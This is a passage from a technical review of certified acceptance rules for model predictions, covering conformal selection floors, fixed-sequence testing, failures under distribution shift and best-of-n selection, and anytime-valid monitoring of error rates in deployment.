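Most of the wrong certificates missed the target only slightly. In seven of the settings, the median true error among them was 4% to 12% above the target, so a rule certified at 11% might have a true error rate of about 12%. One in ten was at least 13% to 28% above the target, depending on the setting. The two certificates in the last row were worse, with true errors 54% and 63% above the target.

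The formula also gives only an upper limit on the share of issued certificates that are wrong. In the second row, that limit is 89%, but the actual share was 1.6%. A low firing probability is a reason to doubt a certificate, but it does not prove the certificate false. An operator who wants a stronger guarantee can choose a smaller delta, but this also lowers the firing probability.

The firing probability has to be estimated. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which selects safe training data for software agents, proposes reporting an estimate beside every threshold, together with delta divided by a cautious lower value of that estimate. Both can be calculated from the labels already collected. However, a lucky calibration set tends to make the estimate too high, and a lucky set is what the operator is worried about. Balaji instead forecasts the firing probability by simulation before anyone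 labels the calibration cases. The forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average, when the average firing probability was 28%, but they ranked the 21 pairs fairly well.

### A better place to start the search

A sharper confidence bound would not have helped these certificates. For a fixed number of accepted cases, the exact binomial test passes every error count that delta permits, so no other non-randomized test based on the same count can pass more samples without breaking the guarantee. In Balaji's data, with the target set to the model's overall error rate, the exact limit accepted 21% of solutions on average, compared with 16% for the Hoeffding and Bentkus combination and 9% for a betting bound. Neither alternative did better than the exact limit for any of the 21 pairs.

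Dividing delta among 20 thresholds is what costs so much. Balaji's alternative is a fixed-sequence test that starts at or above the floor:

1. Use the training data to fix thresholds that accept 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of cases.
2. Calculate the floor for a single test at the full delta, and multiply it by a constant between 1 and 4.
3. Start at the strictest threshold expected to accept at least that many calibration cases.
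4. Test each threshold in turn at the full delta, stop at the first failure, and use the last one that passed.

The constant matters because a test at the floor passes only if there are no errors. With alpha and delta at 10%, the floor is 22 cases. A constant of three raises the starting point to 66 cases and allows three errors. Balaji chooses the constant by simulation, using the score's performance on the training data. The thresholds, their order and the starting point are set before calibration, so the usual proof for fixed-sequence testing applies.

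At three quarters of the model's error rate, this raised average acceptance from 5% to 16% and the average firing probability from 10% to 28%. It accepted more than the standard procedure for all 21 pairs. Testing only the starting threshold gave an average acceptance of 10%, so about half of the gain in acceptance came from the good start and half from the steps after it.

The new procedure is less conservative, so a larger share of its certificates can be wrong. In the four simulated settings where it issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of its certificates were wrong, compared with about 0.3% to 2% under the standard procedure. The new procedure issues certificates more often, which lowers the upper limit on this share (delta divided by the probability of issuing a certificate). But it does not control the share itself, which rose as that probability fell.

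An acceptance rate of 16% is still low, and more labels help only if the score is good. Balaji measures score quality by the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one. In simulations where this chance was 76%, the procedure issued a certificate in most runs with about 200 labelled problems or more, and accepted half of all solutions with about 500 or more. When the chance was 66%, it did not accept half even with 3,000 problems.

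### Why conformal selection needs known errors

Conformal selection has a floor of its own, which depends on the number of wrong outputs in the calibration set. In the stricter version that Balaji uses, k wrong outputs give a smallest possible p-value of 1/(k + 1). To accept R outputs from a batch of m, this must be at most alpha × R/m, so the operator accepts either nothing or at least

m / (alpha × (k + 1))

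outputs. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, gives the example of 2,000 candidates, a 10% target and 199 known errors, where the minimum is 100. If only 40 of the candidates are good, any selection is at least 60% wrong. To keep the average at 10%, the method can then select anything at most about 16% of the time, however well the score ranks the candidates.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, had already found that the number of known errors should be around m divided by the product of alpha and the number of good candidates that the score can detect. They proved that in the hardest cases, where there are few such candidates, no other method could work with substantially fewer known errors. They applied their method to a search for faint galaxies, testing about 3.3 million local peaks in the image data. The local dips, with their signs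 reversed, supplied a similar number of examples of what a peak looks like when there is no galaxy.

A language model's operator is in the opposite position, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors to calibrate on. With 25 wrong solutions and a 10% target, the operator has to accept at least 38.5% of the batch or none of it. Six of Balaji's seven models averaged only 6 to 24 errors in their calibration sets. For Qwen3-8B, the operator would have had to accept at least 79 solutions from a batch of 55, so no selection was possible. The method worked regularly only for the weakest model, which got two thirds of the problems wrong and made about 108 calibration errors.

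## What happened to the error among accepted predictions when conditions changed, 2019 to 2026

An acceptance rule loses its guarantee when conditions change, but the error rate among accepted predictions may still stay within the target. Experiments since 2019 show how often it does. When the error rate exceeds the target, it is sometimes because the score no longer ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and sometimes because more wrong predictions score above the old threshold even though the ranking still holds.

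### Scores on corrupted images

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The same year, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. One was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that its probabilities match its accuracy on held-out data. They found that this method often fails under even moderate shift, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

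An acceptance rule depends more on ranking predictions well than on estimating probabilities accurately. Rabanser and Papernot tested the ranking directly in 2025 on CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital. As the shift became more severe, the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

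Part of that widening occurs simply because the model makes more errors, so an imperfect score can misrank more of them even if it ranks as well as before. The results of Lehmann and colleagues allow a rough check. They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for a simple classifier, on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

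| Images | Average accuracy | Gap from a perfect ranking | Gap for a random ranking, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.8 points | 15 points |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 14.8 points | 35 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 18.7 points | 37 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 20.1 points | 28 points |

The gap is how much the selective error exceeds that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all acceptance rates. The last column is calculated from the average accuracy. On clean images, the gap was about a quarter of the gap for a random ranking. It was at least half under medium cloud and about 70% or more under the heaviest cloud. The ranking was therefore worse under cloud but probably still carried some information, so declining the least trusted cases would still have removed some errors.

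Lehmann and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy from declining the least confident 10% of predictions. As the corruption worsened, the average gain fell towards zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. When overall accuracy was 15%, even a perfect confidence ranking could raise accuracy on the remaining 90% of predictions to only 16.7%.

The more serious problem for a fixed threshold is that many wrong predictions kept high confidence. Averaged over the corruptions, about 10% of the test images were wrong with confidence above 0.9, even though the corruption had shifted their internal representations more than those of most images. The share was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs, so specialised training did not help. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not reduce the overconfidence under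 medium cloud.

### Engineering predictions beyond the tested range

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on engineering tasks where the answer is a number, such as the strength of concrete or the remaining life of an engine. They therefore measured the coverage of 95% intervals, not the error among accepted predictions. When the new cases resembled the old ones, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under severe shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. No method did consistently better than the others.

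Tuning the methods on the old data tended to help under mild shift, but not reliably under severe shift. Under severe shift, the correlation between improvement on held-out cases from the old conditions and improvement on cases from the new conditions was only 0.04.

Weighted conformal prediction, the one method that could abstain, did so in 85% of cases on average under severe shift. Coverage in the remaining cases stayed near 95%, apart from failures such as the concrete predictions described earlier. An engineer using it would have avoided most of the bad intervals but kept few predictions.

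Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, failed less severely. They still gave wider intervals to predictions with larger errors, but the intervals were too narrow overall. An operator could still rank predictions by interval width, but the old threshold would be wrong, and setting a new one would require labels from the new conditions.

### A threshold from one task used on others

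Without shift, a certified rule often has some margin below its target error. Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* study, which included no deliberately shifted images, certified a rule with an upper limit on error of 4.03%, against a target of 5%. By the earlier formula for shifts of limited size, that certificate would still hold at 5% under any shift of up to about 0.8%, but changing the task is a far larger shift.

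Balaji trained scores and set thresholds on school maths problems, then applied them unchanged to the same models' answers to science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA), yes-or-no questions that need several steps (StrategyQA) and logic puzzles. The target was each model's overall error rate on the maths problems. The test covered seven models and three scores, in 72 combinations of model, task and score.

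In 45 combinations, the new task was harder, meaning that the model's overall error rate on it was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of these, by up to 28 percentage points. In the other 27 combinations, the task was easier and the error rate among accepted answers always met the target. Accepting every answer would have met it too, so little of that success was due to abstention.

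The table gives five examples. The acceptance rates include calibration sets that led to no certificate.

| Model and score | Target | New task | Error, all answers | Accepted | Error, accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | Science questions | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | Yes-or-no questions | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 16% | Everyday reasoning | 20% | 5% | 10% |
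| Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities | 22% | Logic puzzles | 41% | 33% | 42% |
| OLMo-3-7B, probe | 34% | Logic puzzles | 63% | 35% | 62% |

Across all the combinations, the error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the new task's overall error rate, so the rule was barely better than accepting every answer. The rule also did not reliably accept a smaller share of answers on harder tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule based on token probabilities accepted 15% of maths solutions but 33% of answers to the logic puzzles, even though the model got the puzzles wrong about twice as often.

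Abstention helped in three of the five harder combinations that stayed within the target, all of them Qwen3.5-4B on everyday reasoning. The model was wrong on 20% of those questions overall, but on only 10% to 16% of the answers the rule accepted, depending on which of the three scores was used. In the other two combinations, the rule accepted almost no answers.

The choice of target may exaggerate the failure somewhat. Accepting every maths solution would have met the target, so the thresholds did not have to be strict. Stricter thresholds might have kept out more errors on the new tasks, but an operator could not have known that without labels from those tasks. The 72 combinations also come from only seven models, so they are not 72 independent pieces of evidence.

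### More requests that the system cannot handle

Priye and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see what each repair can do. They used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a conversational assistant. Some of the requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's tasks. These made up 6.25% of the cases the researchers used to build and certify their rules but 18.18% of the official test set, so even a standard benchmark can contain a large shift.

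In controlled tests with five trained models, the share of out-of-scope requests was raised to 30%. Conditional shift was also simulated by turning some confident, correct predictions into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. The target was an error rate of at most 10%.

| Change | Response | Selective error | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old rule | 24.7% | – |
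| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the true shares | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 13.3% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Recalibrate on new labels | 8.7% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | Recalibrate on new labels | – | 0% |

The error rates cover only the runs in which the system accepted something. Reweighting with the true shares brought the error rate back within the target, but the system then accepted fewer than half of the requests. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because if every accepted out-of-scope request counts as an error, no rule could accept more than about 78% of requests and still meet this target.

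Part of the rest probably comes from having fewer calibration cases. Priye and colleagues reweighted by rejection sampling, which randomly discards calibration cases until their mix matches that of the new data. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% this way discards about five in six in-scope requests and leaves about a fifth of the calibration set.

Operators rarely know the new shares and have to estimate them. When Priye and colleagues did this with a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones, the system accepted more requests, but its error exceeded the target. It still did much better than the old rule.

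Reweighting could not correct the conditional shift, because the requests had not changed, but new labels revealed it. At the 5% level, recalibration met the target again but roughly halved the acceptance rate. At the 10% level, it accepted nothing. This was the right result, because with a tenth of the confident correct predictions turned into errors, hardly any threshold on the same score could have had a true error rate below 10%.

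### Keeping the best of several candidates

An operator can also cause a shift without changing the questions. Many systems have a language model write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. If the operator set the threshold using single answers, it now applies to a different population, the highest-scoring answer to each question.

Suppose half of a model's answers score above the threshold. Suppose also that the highest-scoring 2% of all its answers are wrong and the other 48% above the threshold are correct. With one answer per question, 2/50, or 4%, of the accepted answers are wrong. If the system instead generates 32 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one comes from the wrong 2% is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%. Whenever that happens, the system keeps a wrong answer, so nearly half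 of the accepted answers are wrong, although neither the model nor the score has changed.

Real scores also tend to be higher for correct answers, which has the opposite effect. Balaji measured the net effect on new maths problems, using two models and 32 solutions to each problem. In each of 1,000 random splits, Balaji set the threshold on single solutions to half of the problems and tested it on the winners from the other half. The target error rates were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table shows the error rate among accepted solutions as a multiple of the target, counting only splits that produced a certificate.

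| Model and score | Certificates issued | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In three of the four cases, the error rate was below the target with one solution and above it with 32. For Qwen3-4B's probe, it reached about 15% against a target of 10%. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 45 of the 1,000 splits, all drawn from the same 243 problems, but the rise appeared with both models.

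The exception was Qwen3.5-4B's probe, which was also the strongest score. On the original maths problems, it ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for Qwen3-4B's probe. Using it to choose the best of 32 solutions lowered the model's overall error rate from 20% to 12%. With Qwen3-4B's probe, accuracy peaked at the best of two solutions and had fallen by about 3 points at the best of 32. An operator therefore cannot assume that other probes are safe for selecting solutions because Qwen3.5-4B's was.

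The usual failure count would have hidden the problem. The accepted solutions missed the target in never more than 5.6% of splits, well within the 10% that delta allowed, because most splits produced no certificate.

### Recalibrating under the same selection rule

The remedy is to put the calibration set through the same contest, a correction that Balaji credits to Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren:

1. For each calibration problem, generate n solutions and score them all.
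2. Keep the one with the highest score and grade only that one.
3. Set the threshold on these graded winners.
4. In use, select with the same score and the same n.

The selected calibration cases and the selected new cases then come from the same process, so the usual proofs apply again, as they did when Bao and colleagues recalibrated prediction sets for selected cases.

Calibration requires the same number of labels, but the operator has to generate n times as many solutions. Earlier grades of single solutions are mostly useless, because few of those solutions would have won. Changing n or the score means grading a new set of winners.

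The larger drawback was that, with the best of 32, the average acceptance rate fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. For Qwen3.5-4B's probe, it rose from 9% to 22% because the winners' overall error rate was below the target.

In the other three cases, much of the loss comes from errors among the winners rather than excessive caution. The winners picked by Qwen3-4B's probe, for example, were wrong about 14% of the time, against a target of 10%. The winners also all have high scores, which probably makes the score less useful for telling correct ones from wrong ones. A separate score for the final decision might help, but Balaji did not test one.

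### Watching the error rate in use

An operator who cannot predict the next shift can monitor the rule instead. Monitoring the inputs needs no labels, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest using a network's internal activations for this, since the network's confidence was unreliable under shift. But an alarm based on inputs does not show whether selective error has risen. It could go off for the 27 easier combinations in Balaji's experiment, where the rule stayed within its target, and miss the conditional shift that Priye and colleagues simulated, where the requests did not change.

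To measure selective error, the operator needs the true answers for some of the accepted predictions, which nobody would otherwise check. The operator should choose these predictions at random, because relying on user complaints, for example, would miss errors that users do not notice.

Because the labels arrive over time, the operator also needs a test that stays valid however often it is repeated. In 2022 Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas built one from confidence sequences. It compares an upper limit on the model's original error rate with a lower limit on its error rate in use, which the operator updates with each new label. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the error rate has risen by no more than that tolerance, the chance of an alarm stays below a chosen level no matter how long the test runs.

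A simpler way to monitor the rule is to use the betting method described earlier, but to bet that the error rate is above the target. Suppose the target is 5% and the operator starts with one unit of money. Each error found multiplies the money by 1.5, and each correct prediction multiplies it by about 0.974. The operator can check after every label and stop using the rule if the money reaches 20 units. If the true error rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

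Smaller rises in the error rate take much longer to trigger an alarm. If the error rate jumps to 30% as soon as monitoring begins, the money reaches 20 after about 30 checks on average. A jump to 10% takes about 190 checks, and a jump to 7.5% about 550. If the operator checks one accepted prediction in twenty, 550 checks correspond to 11,000 accepted predictions. About 825 of these would be wrong, compared with the 550 that the target allows.

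A long period with few errors makes this simple monitor slower to detect a later increase. If the system first runs for 1,000 checks with a 2% error rate, the money shrinks to less than a ten-millionth of a unit. A later jump to 7.5% would then take about 3,700 checks to detect instead of 550. The operator can avoid most of this delay by splitting the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so that some of it has not yet been bet when the error rate rises. Each bet then starts with less money, so it must grow by a larger factor to trigger the alarm.

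The monitor that Priye and colleagues tested checked two signals at 40 points fixed in advance, with a Bonferroni correction for the repeated checks, so it was not anytime-valid. It used labels for 5% of requests. When the conditional shift was 2.5%, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. A shift that small may not have broken the 10% target, but if each probe is one labelled request, collecting 2,000 probes takes 40,000 requests, and the shift could cause up to 1,000 extra errors in that time.
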